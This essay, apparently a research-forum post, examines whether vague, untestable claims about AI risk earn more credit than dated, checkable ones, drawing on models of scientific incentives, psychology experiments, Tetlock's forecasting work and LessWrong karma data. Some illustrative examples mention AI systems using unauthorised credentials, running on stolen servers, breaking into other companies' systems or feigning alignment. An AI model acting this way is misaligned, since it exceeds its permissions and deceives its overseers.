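Theory stretching protects a claim from failing. Susan Rvachew, who studies children's speech, complained in 2021 that when she submitted evidence against a theory, editors sent her paper to the theory's author, who would reply that the theory could stretch to cover the new data. In AI safety, the claim that "AI becomes deceptive as it becomes more capable" could stretch to cover a chatbot that flatters its users. An optimist's claim that "ordinary engineering will keep AI under control" could stretch to cover an AI that broke into another company's systems, on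 the grounds that engineers eventually noticed.

Post-hoc precision goes further and can make a vague claim look like a success. Frankenhuis and colleagues give the example of a scientist who claims that people act more impulsively in neighbourhoods where resources are "variable". Data then show the effect where resources rise and fall over time, but not where they differ from block to block. If the scientist now says that the theory was about change over time, it seems to have predicted exactly what happened. Readers may then give the vague claim as much credit as a precise prediction that came true. The model rules this out by assuming that q is below 1, so in such cases it understates the advantage of vagueness.

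Neither practice is wrong if the author admits to it, since people ought to revise their theories when they get new evidence. But readers make a mistake if they count the revised theory's fit with that evidence as a success for the original theory.

Retreating from a bold claim to a modest one is called a motte-and-bailey, after a type of medieval castle. The castle's owners lived on pleasant land, the bailey, and withdrew to a tower on a mound, the motte, when somebody attacked. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel borrowed the name for doctrines that combine a bold claim people want to believe with a modest one they can defend. Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) gives an AI example. Some people were certain that there would be a "singularity", because the word only meant that technology would become too strange to imagine. The rest of the time, they used it to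 mean an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself more intelligent, a claim that needs far more evidence. Someone who argues like this loses nothing when a critic refutes the bold claim, and can return to it later.

It's easy to make this accusation unfairly. Shackel explained in a piece for the Oxford Uehiro Centre that a motte and bailey is a body of beliefs, so different people can hold the two parts. He thinks critics may fairly object when some believers advance the bold claim while others shield them by defending the modest one. That seems right when they share a doctrine. But people who worry about AI disagree with one another, and a critic who lumps them together will see retreats that nobody made. Slate Star Codex calls the opposite error "weak-manning", attacking a side through its least representative members. A sensible check is to ask whether the accused would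 be content if everyone accepted only the modest claim. Somebody who wants more safety research might well be, because "this could be dangerous" is enough to justify it, but a worldwide halt needs a stronger premise, which its supporters should have to defend.

Evaluators can also favour untestable claims by penalising precision, since a more exact plan gives reviewers more to fault. Frankenhuis and colleagues describe grant reviewers who criticise the planned sample size in one proposal and pass others that don't state one at all. They also cite evidence that reviewers give more weight to bad points than to good ones. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an AI will run for a month on stolen servers by 2033, critics can dispute the 20%, the month and the meaning of "stolen". They have no such details to dispute when a writer says that AI may eventually pose a grave threat. In the model,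 penalising precision lowers p instead of raising q, but it has the same effect on the choice.

In a study of British research assessment, machine-learning models trained on scientists' mock ratings gave higher scores to abstracts that were harder to read. Frankenhuis and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward for ambiguity, but the evidence is weak because equations and exact technical terms also make text harder to read.

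### When tests are weak

A bad theory can also win without being vague. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) shows this with a model of academic careers. Two theories compete, and one is better, but nobody knows which. Established scientists train students who share their theory, and then decide which young scientists get permanent jobs. They judge the quality of each candidate's research, but slightly favour candidates who agree with them. A field has high power if unbiased judges would usually reject followers of the worse theory.

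Suppose unbiased judges would hire 60% of the candidates who hold the better theory and 50% of those who hold the worse one. The field's power is then 50%. Now add a bias of 20%, which raises or lowers the judges' error rates by a fifth according to which theory they hold:

| Chance of being hired | Judge holds the better theory | Judge holds the worse theory |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate holds the better theory | 68% | 52% |
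| Candidate holds the worse theory | 40% | 60% |

If only 10% of judges hold the better theory, its followers get jobs 53.6% of the time (0.1 × 68% + 0.9 × 52%), and followers of the worse theory get them 58% of the time. The better theory shrinks further in the next generation, even though its followers do better research on average. It needs more than 22% of the judges to start growing. In general, the share it needs is:

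½ × [1 − (1 − s) ÷ (s × bias)]

Here s is the sum of two error rates for unbiased judges, who reject 40% of the better candidates and hire 50% of the worse ones. If improved tests cut the second rate to 40%, the result becomes negative, so the better theory wins however few followers it starts with. If the tests can't distinguish the theories at all, the threshold is 50%, and whichever theory has the majority takes over.

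Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate this with four historical cases. Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun in 1543, but it had few converts for almost a century, until Galileo's telescopes provided strong tests. In medicine, the tests existed but doctors' careers didn't depend on them. The Paris physician Pierre Louis found in the 1830s that pneumonia patients who were bled early died 76% more often than those who were bled later. Doctors kept bleeding patients anyway, and a leading textbook still recommended local bloodletting for some patients in 1942. These cases show that the pattern can occur, but not how often, because historians can recognise it only where the better theory won in the end.

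The bloodletting case may be more worrying for AI safety. Even excellent tests of claims about AI could change nothing if funders and voters ignored the results. Claims about superintelligence also have very little test power at present. In this model, a forum where most people expect catastrophe and a company where most people don't could each drift towards unanimity while reading the same evidence. That would happen however clearly anyone wrote, so the popularity of an untestable claim in either place is poor evidence that its vagueness helped.

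Judging theories by how well they fit known facts makes matters worse. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, ran 2,301 simulations of scientists who collect data, fit theories to it and borrow from colleagues. Because they had designed the simulated world, they could compare how good a theory looked with how good it was. Theories generally looked better than they were, and the gap was wider when scientists strongly preferred to borrow from theories that looked successful. This borrowing improved the worst theories but made the best ones worse, because everybody explored the same ideas.

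Louis and Dubova then searched for the habits that would make theories look as successful as possible. In all six of their test environments, the search settled on the most flexible theories available. A flexible theory can fit both the real pattern and the chance variation in old data, so it looks good until new data arrive. In the sandbox test, the theory that "anything could happen" might have looked as good as any other if its proponent had not had to write down probabilities beforehand. The simulated theories can all be tested on new data, so the simulations show how flexible theories get undeserved credit but are weaker evidence about claims that no new data could test.

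### Forces that favour precision

A precise prediction can show that its author is competent. With the values in the example above, precision is the better choice for anyone who succeeds more than 65% of the time (0.45 + 0.30 − 0.10). Suppose good forecasters notice this and become precise, while the rest stay vague. Readers will gradually learn that vague writers tend to be weaker forecasters and give them less credit. If q falls to 0.35, the threshold drops to 55%, so more writers switch to precision and vagueness looks even worse. This only works if readers learn who succeeded. Otherwise, a bad forecaster can look competent by inventing dates.

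Concrete stories are also easier to remember. "In March 2028 an AI agent will empty a bank" is probably more memorable than "AI creates financial risks". That should help precise claims spread, but it doesn't help them survive if the predicted event fails to happen. A story can also be vivid without being testable if its author leaves out the date.

An audience that keeps records may be the most powerful of these forces. In the example, vague work loses its advantage once q drops below 0.40. If readers give no credit to an author they catch stretching a claim, and the usual 0.45 otherwise, they need to catch only a little over one in nine such authors to bring q below that level. Smaldino and McElreath's model would need much more checking because its newcomers copy the most successful researchers, including the few careless ones nobody caught, while newcomers in this model copy the average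 researcher of each type.

Copying the most successful researchers can also spread precision, if vague work is rewarded less than a precise success. Suppose each newcomer looks at ten people who have just finished one project and copies whoever did best. Even if only 10% of people are precise, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the ten is precise and has succeeded. That person will have done better than every vague researcher, so the precise share rises from 10% to about 46% in a single round. This would not happen if vague researchers could pass off their claims as precise successes afterwards. We therefore need to know whether AI safety's best-known figures owe their standing to predictions they made clearly in advance or to ones they clarified later.

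Finally, claims constrain each other. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* describes how a false claim that a field has accepted keeps conflicting with other facts until researchers have to re-examine it. Disproving it then earns more credit than a negative result usually would. The same can happen to a claim about superintelligence that rests on many premises about today's systems. If the claim has no such premises, researchers may never find a fact that conflicts with it.

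### What the models would lead us to expect in AI safety

Most of these models describe academic science, and some of their assumptions look doubtful for AI safety. Smaldino and McElreath think their conclusion holds if negative results are hard to publish or if less effort means more output. Anyone can post a negative result on LessWrong. But people who put less effort into each post can presumably write more of them, which can bring more karma, so the forum may reward volume as universities do.

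The assumption that precise work takes more effort is weaker. Adding "by 2033" to a claim takes a few seconds and writing good resolution criteria perhaps a few hours, while a long theoretical argument can take years. If both kinds of work require 0.20 of effort, precise work has a net reward of 0.40 and vague work 0.25, and the prediction reverses.

Frankenhuis and colleagues also assume that vague work is less useful. But in AI safety, some of the vaguest questions are the most important. A reader may reasonably prefer a rough argument about whether superintelligence would kill everyone to an exact forecast of next year's test scores. Vague work would then earn more credit because of its subject, without anyone making a mistake. This is another reason to compare testable and untestable claims on the same subject.

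Readers also vote on a forecast for 2033 when it appears, years before anyone knows whether it was right. If nobody goes back to it, the credit a precise forecaster gets doesn't depend on accuracy. The winners might then be forecasters who confidently give specific dates and are wrong, much like the careless laboratories. That would be bad for the field, but it would contradict the hypothesis that untestable claims do better.

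Each model leads us to expect something different, and each could fail:

| Model | What we should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Smaldino and McElreath: copying the most productive | Newcomers imitate the most prolific authors, and the average quality of work falls over the years | Quality holds steady although prolific authors get most of the credit |
| Frankenhuis and colleagues: credit minus cost | Vague claims become more common where nobody keeps records, and less common after people start to | Dated claims become more common without any record-keeping |
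| Akerlof and Michaillat: biased judges and weak tests | Evaluators favour work they agree with, and the majority view in each place grows until a strong test appears | Ratings don't depend on agreement, or minority views grow without new tests |
| Louis and Dubova: copying what looks successful | The most popular theories explain past events well but predict new ones no better than their rivals | Popular theories also predict new events better |

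A single survey of popular posts could not test most of these expectations, because they are about change over time. If most famous claims about AI risk turned out to be untestable, the field might have started that way. A better test would be to find a forum or funder that began checking old claims on a known date, and compare the share of new claims with dates attached before and after the checking began.

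## Evidence from psychology and other sciences

Vague claims can win if people like untestable beliefs, or if they punish authors whose predictions fail. In *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability*, Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015) tested the first possibility directly in four experiments on religion and politics, with 575 participants in all.

| Participants | What they read | Result |
|---|---|---|
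| Religious people | Either that science might one day investigate God's existence, or that it never could | Those who read "never could" reported stronger belief |
| American adults | That anyone could look up President Obama's record on issues such as job creation | Opponents softened their criticism and, to a lesser extent, supporters softened their praise |
| Religious people | Either that the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, removed society's need for God, or something uncritical | Those who read the criticism gave more weight to reasons nobody can test, such as that a moral life is impossible without God, and relatively less to archaeological evidence |
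| Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage | Either that children raised by same-sex couples did well, or that they did badly | People whose side the data contradicted saw the issue more as a matter of opinion |

The first two experiments concern how strongly people hold a belief. Friesen suggests that people may express untestable beliefs in more extreme ways, or that the prospect of a test may restrain them. Fradera (2015), in *When our beliefs are threatened by facts, we turn to unfalsifiable justifications*, favors the second explanation for the first experiment, in which he says religious people wavered when they thought science might settle the question. Comparing the two groups can't show which message made the difference, because that would require a third group that read neither. If the prospect of a test restrains people, asking AI writers to put dates on their claims should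 make them more moderate. If untestability emboldens them, it might be enough to stop telling readers that a question can never be settled.

The other two experiments are about what people do when evidence goes against them. They measured people's reasons and how they classified the issue, so they don't show that changing either helped anyone keep a belief. They do suggest how it could, since the next test is less likely to undermine the belief of someone who has stopped relying on testable reasons. Friesen sees this in the American debate over the Affordable Care Act. Opponents predicted that premiums would soar and that the number of uninsured people wouldn't fall. When the data suggested otherwise, some objected instead that it was wrong to spend other people's money on health insurance. They may have thought so all along and only talked about it more once their other arguments had failed.

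These four experiments are fairly small, averaging 144 people each. With two groups of 72, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.47 standard deviations, and could easily miss a smaller one. Nobody seems to have directly replicated any of the four. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, cite estimates that about 64% of psychology studies replicate, with effects about two-thirds as large as the originals. Those figures are a reasonable starting guess for these experiments too.

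### The flood that never came

The most famous study of belief after a failed prediction would, if correct, count against the hypothesis, because writers have little reason to avoid dated predictions if people believe a prophecy more after it fails. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife living near Chicago, prophesied that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretences, along with several paid observers. When neither the flood nor the saucers arrived, Martin announced a "Christmas message" from the aliens, saying that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists reported that committed members kept their faith and began eagerly seeking converts.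 Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with the facts or with their own behaviour.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared *When Prophecy Fails* with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time. He found that the group had sought converts well before the flood was due. The book says that one announcement went to more than fifty editors and publishers and that none of them printed it, but a magazine did. Riecken also took an active part in the group he was observing, which revered him as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then came back and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened up and wrote the Christmas message.

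The group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She went on to teach new followers for decades, but the 24 volumes of her teachings contain no defense of the prophecy or the Christmas message. Kelly concludes that the three psychologists knowingly misled their readers. He has good evidence that belief in the prophecy didn't last, though he accepts that members stood by it for several days.

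But Martin never stopped believing in aliens, and neither did Charles and Lillian Laughead, her most important followers. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly should have paid more attention to how their commitment deepened after the failure. Kelly argues that only belief in Martin's specific prophecy counts, because that is what the events refuted. For the hypothesis about untestable claims, it matters more that the same people gave up the dated prophecy but kept their belief in aliens, which had no date. Within two years, Martin told a newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm.

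A single anecdote hints that avoiding a specific date also helped protect a person's reputation. A Detroit medium called Neva Dell Hunter had warned against attaching weight to any particular date for the flood. When she held an important séance in early 1955, a woman close to the Laugheads was deliberately excluded. Hunter evidently still had a following, while association with the people who had promoted a date was embarrassing. The wider belief in aliens also had other advantages. The Laugheads held it before they met Martin, many people around them shared it, and a missing flood is weak evidence against it.

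Most studies of other groups found that they were weaker after a prediction with a set date failed. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) describes a Baha'i sect whose members entered fallout shelters in 1980, expecting a third of the world's population to die within an hour. The sect survived but lost members, conviction and enthusiasm. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that they made less effort to win converts after a failed prediction. A second article by Kelly, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), reviewed the published cases and found that the most common outcome was the end of the group.

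Kelly also thinks that earlier scholars overestimated how many groups survive a failed prophecy, because groups that still exist are easier to study. One influential review gave five examples of survival. According to Kelly, two of those groups fell apart immediately, a third lost many of its members, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth. A researcher who began with the AI doctrines that are famous today would likewise overestimate how many doctrines survive failed predictions.

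Cognitive dissonance theory doesn't depend on Martin's group. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a defence of the theory co-written by the psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones, points out that Festinger and his colleagues said belief would intensify only under certain conditions. It also cites a 1975 experiment in which Christians read an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who accepted the article as true later reported a stronger belief in his divinity. Few AI researchers will face evidence that contradicts their identity so directly, but the experiment was at least a controlled test.

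The defence is less convincing in its response to a critical article in *The New Yorker*. The reporter had left out objections from two experts on dissonance, and the defenders count this as further support for the theory, because dissonance leads people to avoid unwelcome information. But reporters omit material for many reasons, and the defenders would hardly have counted it against the theory if this one had quoted both experts at length. Popper criticised Adler's theory on the same grounds, arguing that any behaviour could be interpreted as confirming it.

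A LessWrong reader discussing *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* pointed out that, if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues saw their own prediction fail, misreported the result and then persuaded many people, much as their theory says believers do. Their account was testable from the start, since Martin was easy to find and gave interviews, but it remained influential for nearly 70 years because so few people checked.

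### Findings that fail and still get cited

Scientists often keep citing results that others have failed to reproduce. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers whose experiments other researchers had repeated in three large projects. The papers came from leading journals in psychology, economics and general science. By the end of 2019, those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded. The gap was about 16 citations a year, and it didn't close after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked acknowledged the failure.

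Other scientists had bet on the results before the replications took place, and they predicted them well, so experts could tell which papers were doubtful. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals published these papers anyway because editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. They couldn't test this explanation, but it would fit the citation gap, since interesting papers also attract more citations.

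Not everyone finds the same pattern. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations don't predict whether a psychology study will replicate. Clark and colleagues took 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and compared each paper's citations after the failure with the number expected from its earlier history. The average fell from 24.1 to 20.8 a year, or 14%, and the shortfall grew over time. They can't rule out other causes, such as wider criticism of old methods in the same years.

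The two sets of results are compatible. If a paper that fails to replicate was getting 40 citations a year and a sound paper gets 24, the failed paper still gets about 34 after a 14% drop. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy may also have had too few papers to detect a drop of that size. Only 40 of theirs had failed to replicate, and Clark and colleagues calculated that their own study would need about 100 to reliably detect the immediate part of the drop.

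None of this shows that untestable claims spread better. All 80 papers made testable claims, or nobody could have found that they failed. What the citation studies do tell us is how much an author loses when a testable claim turns out wrong, and the answer seems to be surprisingly little. That is bad news for science, but it also weakens the argument for vagueness. In the earlier example of credit and cost, precise work succeeded 60% of the time and cost 0.30, while vague work had a net payoff of 0.35. A precise claim that failed earned nothing. Suppose instead that it earns a fraction f of what a success earns. Precise work is then the better choice if:

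0.60 + 0.40 × f − 0.30 > 0.35

This holds whenever f is above 0.125, so an author who keeps more than an eighth of the credit after a failure does better by being precise. Psychologists whose findings fail to replicate apparently keep most of their citations, but they have the advantage that everyone first thought the finding was a success. People who forecast AI progress may have a similar advantage, because readers reward a forecast years before it can fail.

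### Famous and wrong

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years checking whether political experts could predict events. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that Tetlock offered experts three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Each expert divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely each one was. In *The problem with punditry*, published in The Jerusalem Post, Tetlock says he collected thousands of predictions from hundreds of experts about dozens of countries.

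On average, the experts did only slightly better than random guessing. According to a summary by Marquette University Law School, only fame consistently predicted accuracy, and the more famous experts were less accurate. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were "more overconfident" than their obscure colleagues. This may be because television bookers and reporters prefer guests who make strong, coherent points, or because fame makes people overconfident. Tetlock's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

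Confident experts also seem to benefit from what audiences remember. Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. He told WNYC Studios, in *The Guessing Game*, that hedgehogs made a disproportionate share of the most spectacularly far-sighted predictions of the last 50 years, although foxes did clearly better on average. An audience that remembers only the spectacular successes will conclude that hedgehogs are the better forecasters.

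Tetlock's findings suggest that writers who hedge get less attention. This counts against one form of the complaint about AI safety, that its writers hedge everything so that nobody can hold them to a claim. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he advises experts who want media attention not to be diffident. But confident claims can also be untestable. Two examples that would suit television are "If anyone builds it, everyone will die" and "Engineers will always keep AI under control."

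A confident claim can also be easy to refute. According to Tetlock, the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 American election, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. Her loss was 15 times as likely under the 70% forecast as under the 98% forecast (0.30 divided by 0.02). A pundit who said "history is on Clinton's side" would have sounded just as sure, but could have kept making that claim after she lost.

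Tetlock's data can't tell us which of these confident pundits does better, because he made everyone answer questions with definite outcomes. An experimenter could find out by showing different readers one of four versions of a claim:

| | Dated | Undated |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | "AI agents will empty a bank by March 2028." | "AI agents will empty a bank." |
| Hedged | "There is a 30% chance that AI agents will empty a bank by March 2028." | "AI agents might empty a bank some day." |

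The readers would say how much they believed the claim and whether they would share it. If confidence attracts them, they should favor the top row with or without a date. The hypothesis predicts that they will favor the right-hand column in both rows.

### What reviewers reward

Grant panels and research assessors give out a more valuable kind of credit than television producers do, and some indirect evidence suggests that they favour obscure or vague work. In the British study of hard-to-read abstracts by Thompson and colleagues (2022), the scores came from models, not real assessors. The study measured difficulty with the Flesch reading ease score, which depends only on the length of words and sentences. That score rates the extremely vague claim "AI may harm us all" as very easy to read, and the exact claim "Mythos 5.2 used unauthorised credentials in 3.1% of evaluated scenarios" as much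 harder.

Research by Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) suggests that grant reviewers give bad points more weight than good ones, which could penalise precision even if reviewers don't favour vagueness. For example, a detailed proposal might give reviewers eight things to judge, of which they like five and dislike three, while a vague proposal makes two general promises, both of which they like. Each proposal scores two if good and bad points count equally, but if bad points count double, the detailed proposal falls to minus one while the vague one stays at two.

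That depends on reviewers ignoring what a proposal leaves out. A reviewer who counts a missing sample size as a fault would mark the vague proposal down too. To test this, a funder of AI safety research could send some reviewers a proposal with its planned sample size and others the same proposal without it, then compare the scores. This would be cheap, though reviewers would have to agree beforehand to take part in an unspecified test.

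### Would AI researchers behave the same way?

LessWrong readers differ from a sample of religious Americans, and many have technical training, but this may protect them less than they would hope. In Tetlock's study, having a doctorate made almost no difference to an expert's accuracy. Friesen and his colleagues chose religion and politics because people care deeply about them. Someone whose job and friendships depend on a view about AI may care just as much, whether they are an engineer at an AI company or a campaigner for a halt to AI development.

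The findings about fame probably apply more to public discussion of AI risk than to discussion among researchers. Most people hear about AI risk through books, interviews and the news, where confident speakers have the advantages that Tetlock describes. On LessWrong, researchers can post without being chosen by a television booker, and a reader who finds a post too vague can ask for a date in the comments. The claims that spread among researchers could therefore differ from those that spread among the public.

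Corrections should work better on a forum than in journals. Someone who downloads an old psychology paper may not know that others failed to replicate it, whereas a critical comment on LessWrong appears on the same page as the post. But somebody still has to write the comment, and earlier readers have to come back to see it.

Technical fields can also come to reward work that others can check. In systems biology, researchers publish mathematical models of living processes that others can try to rerun. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports that, among models published from 2013 to 2020, the reproducible ones received about 30% more citations than the rest. The advantage is less certain when earlier papers are included, so researchers in the field may have started to favor reproducible models within about a decade. They have a selfish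 reason to do so, because they can use a working model in their own research. Experiments on today's AI systems are useful in the same way when researchers release their code, but it is hard to see how anyone could rerun an argument about superintelligence.

Martin's group had organised itself around one date and collapsed when the date passed. AI safety, by contrast, has many forecasters with different dates, so one failure needn't embarrass the rest. Kelly also found that religious groups survived better when they based a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when they relied on a leader's personal revelations. If something similar holds for AI, a forecaster who extrapolates from public data should keep more readers than one who relies on intuition, even if both miss by the same number of years.

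## Measuring which AI safety claims attract attention

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of how far testable and untestable AI safety claims spread. Searches of the forums and the research literature turn up studies that sort AI safety writing by topic or style, but none that sort it by whether its claims are testable. The available evidence is indirect and mixed.

Citation counts are the least helpful measure. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) charts the growth of the literature since 2016 and the terms that researchers use together. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts both papers and citations. It divides each paper among its authors' institutions and attributes 438 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025 to universities, and 255 to companies. The companies' work is concentrated in alignment and model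 testing. Papers that test models usually report something others can check, so this is slight evidence that checkable work can earn credit. But people may cite a company's paper because they use the company's model, and "alignment" covers both experiments and arguments that nobody can test.

### What forum votes reward

The closest work to the missing study is *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get* (Kniejski, 2025), which examines 189 posts from March to September 2025 that appeared on both the EA Forum and LessWrong. It uses each post's EA Forum karma as a rough measure of quality and estimates how much LessWrong karma posts of each type received for a given amount of EA Forum karma.

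| Type of post | Posts | LessWrong karma per 100 EA Forum karma |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety: risks, predictions, stories, hypothetical scenarios | 71 | 150 |
| AI safety: advice, hiring and other practical matters | 31 | 97 |
| AI safety: news and facts | 32 | 80 |
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 161 |
| Choosing between causes | 24 | 42 |
| Other causes, such as animal welfare | 11 | 34 |

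Among the AI safety posts, speculative ones gained the most, at nearly twice the rate of news. This doesn't clearly support the hypothesis, because the speculative category held whatever didn't fit the other two. It could include both a forecast with a date and resolution criteria and a short story. The other two categories include job adverts and event notices, which hardly make claims at all.

The model also measures only how LessWrong readers differ from EA Forum readers. If both groups gave untestable claims double the karma, each post's two scores would still match, and the model would not detect the preference.

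Kniejski warns that outliers had a large influence. He assumed that a post with no karma on one forum would get none on the other, which makes a post's weight in the estimate grow with the square of its EA Forum score. One post he classified as news and facts had 243 karma there, giving it as much weight as 66 posts with 30 karma each, but it got only 54 on LessWrong. It announced a video about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario full of dates. So part of LessWrong readers' apparently weaker interest in factual posts came from their response to a video about dated predictions.

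Comments give a larger sample. Na and DeDeo (2022), in *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*, grouped words and phrases that tend to occur together into six styles of argument, then compared the votes on comments in each style. Their LessWrong data contained 708,807 replies, with an average score of 3.53. Comments dominated by probability language, such as "more likely" and "almost certainly", scored 0.37 lower, while personal and anecdotal comments scored 0.54 higher. In discussions of AI, however, the penalty for probability language almost disappeared (0.01), and only the personal style had a statistically clear advantage.

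This evidence is about wording, and a commenter can write "almost certainly" without naming anything that would count against the claim. It does suggest that LessWrong readers weren't punishing people for talking about AI in probabilities. Na and DeDeo also studied a Reddit forum where users can mark a comment that changed their mind. Comments in the probabilistic style were 15% more likely than average to earn that mark but got no more votes, so measuring spread by votes alone would have missed their effect.

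The forum's highest-scoring posts include both kinds of claim. On GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, the all-time list begins with Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", which has 908 points and sets out reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. A partly dissenting reply by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has 888. "SolidGoldMagikarp", with 676, reported that certain odd strings of text made language models behave strangely. Readers with access to the models could try the strings themselves. A list of top posts can't show which kind does better, because if nine out of ten AI posts were untestable, untestable posts would take most of the top places even without any advantage.

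High scores don't guarantee later influence either. *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* ranks LessWrong posts from 2022 by how many other posts had linked to them by late 2023:

| Post | Karma | Later links |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI Ruin" | 870 | 158 |
| Christiano's reply | 862 | 27 |
| "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like" | 647 | 16 |
| "A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking" | 367 | 48 |
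| "How likely is deceptive alignment?" | 101 | 47 |

The grokking post describes experiments on small neural networks that suddenly learn to generalise. It has less than half the karma of Christiano's reply but nearly twice as many links. The post on deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI would pretend to share its developers' goals, has almost as many links as the grokking post, though hardly anyone could have tested its main argument in 2022. Researchers seem to build on both experiments and arguments that are hard to test.

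### One sentence that hundreds signed

In May 2023 many of the most powerful people in AI endorsed a claim that fails most of the five questions for testability. The Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the AI extinction statement, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) says that the center's staff verified signatures by email or personal contact and that no leaders from Meta had signed.

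The statement is a recommendation, so no event could refute it directly. It assumes that the risk is large enough to matter, but gives no probability or date. Someone who thought AI had a 1% chance of causing extinction and someone who thought it had a 50% chance could both sign it, and neither would ever have to admit a mistake.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the organisers kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree about particular risks or remedies. He said a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". In the preamble, the organisers wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted experts to see how many others shared that concern. In its LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the center also hoped to make such risks a respectable subject for discussion. Hendrycks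 also told the ABC, as quoted by Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". None of these reasons is about avoiding refutation, but a claim can gain from being untestable even if its writers had other aims.

A more precise sentence might have attracted fewer signatures, because every added detail gives somebody a reason to decline. Suppose the sentence had put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5% or more. If 80% of the 350 signatories had accepted the figure, and 70% of those had accepted the date, only 196 would have signed. These percentages are invented for illustration.

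An open letter published two months earlier asked for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. This was much more specific than the statement, yet over 1,000 people signed it. Few of them worked at the leading AI companies. Those companies' leaders did sign the statement, but they may have preferred it because it didn't ask them to stop work. The center also approached a few prominent experts first, including Hinton, and their names may have attracted others. To separate these explanations, the center could have added a number and a date to the statement in a random half of its invitations and compared how many people signed each version.

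### The missing study, step by step

A researcher should first preregister the question and the analysis by recording both publicly before looking at any scores, and then draw a random sample of posts, including obscure ones. The public dataset *eaforum 260506* gives the text, date, length, score and number of votes for posts on the EA Forum. A similar sample from LessWrong would cover most of the debate between researchers, and a sample of alignment papers would cover work that gets cited. The posts should be at least a year old, so that most of the votes are in and other writers have had time to link to them. The papers should be at least two or three years old.

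Coders have to identify one main claim for each post in the sample, because readers vote on the whole post. The title and opening summary will usually state it. "AGI Ruin" is a list of arguments, so a coder would have to either record it as mixed or choose the conclusion that the arguments support.

Two coders then apply the five questions to each claim without seeing its author, its score or the comments. They also record how confidently each claim is stated, so that the analysis can control for this. Coders will recognise some famous posts anyway, so they should mark the ones they recognise, and the researcher can check whether the result holds without those posts.

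Kappa, the usual measure of agreement between coders, corrects for agreement by chance. If two coders agree on 90% of posts and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.80. A kappa near 0.80 seems achievable, since *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports 0.79 for an audit of eight alignment papers.

Language models could code far more posts than people can. Brooks and two colleagues used models to grade a quarter of all EA Forum posts since the start of 2024 on qualities such as evidence, reasoning and precision. *ea forum cards* describes a similar exercise, in which GPT-5.5 scored posts by 30 leading authors on 41 scales. Neither project has a scale for testability as defined here. Brooks and colleagues judged a model's grading to be better when its grades matched karma more closely. That would be circular in a study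 of what earns karma, so the researcher should check the models against human coders instead.

Measuring how widely a claim spreads requires several metrics: karma, the number of voters, later links from other authors, and, for papers, citations. Authors' links to their own posts shouldn't count. One instalment of a 2022 series on brain-like AI has only 79 karma but 36 later links, largely because the author linked to it from other instalments.

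### Separating the claim from its author

An author's fame is the biggest complication. Suppose a famous writer gets 200 karma for every post and an unknown writer gets 20, whatever they say. The famous writer publishes eight undated posts and two dated ones, and the unknown writer does the reverse. Undated posts then average 164 karma and dated posts 56, although readers don't care about dates. Comparing each author's dated posts with the same author's undated ones removes this effect.

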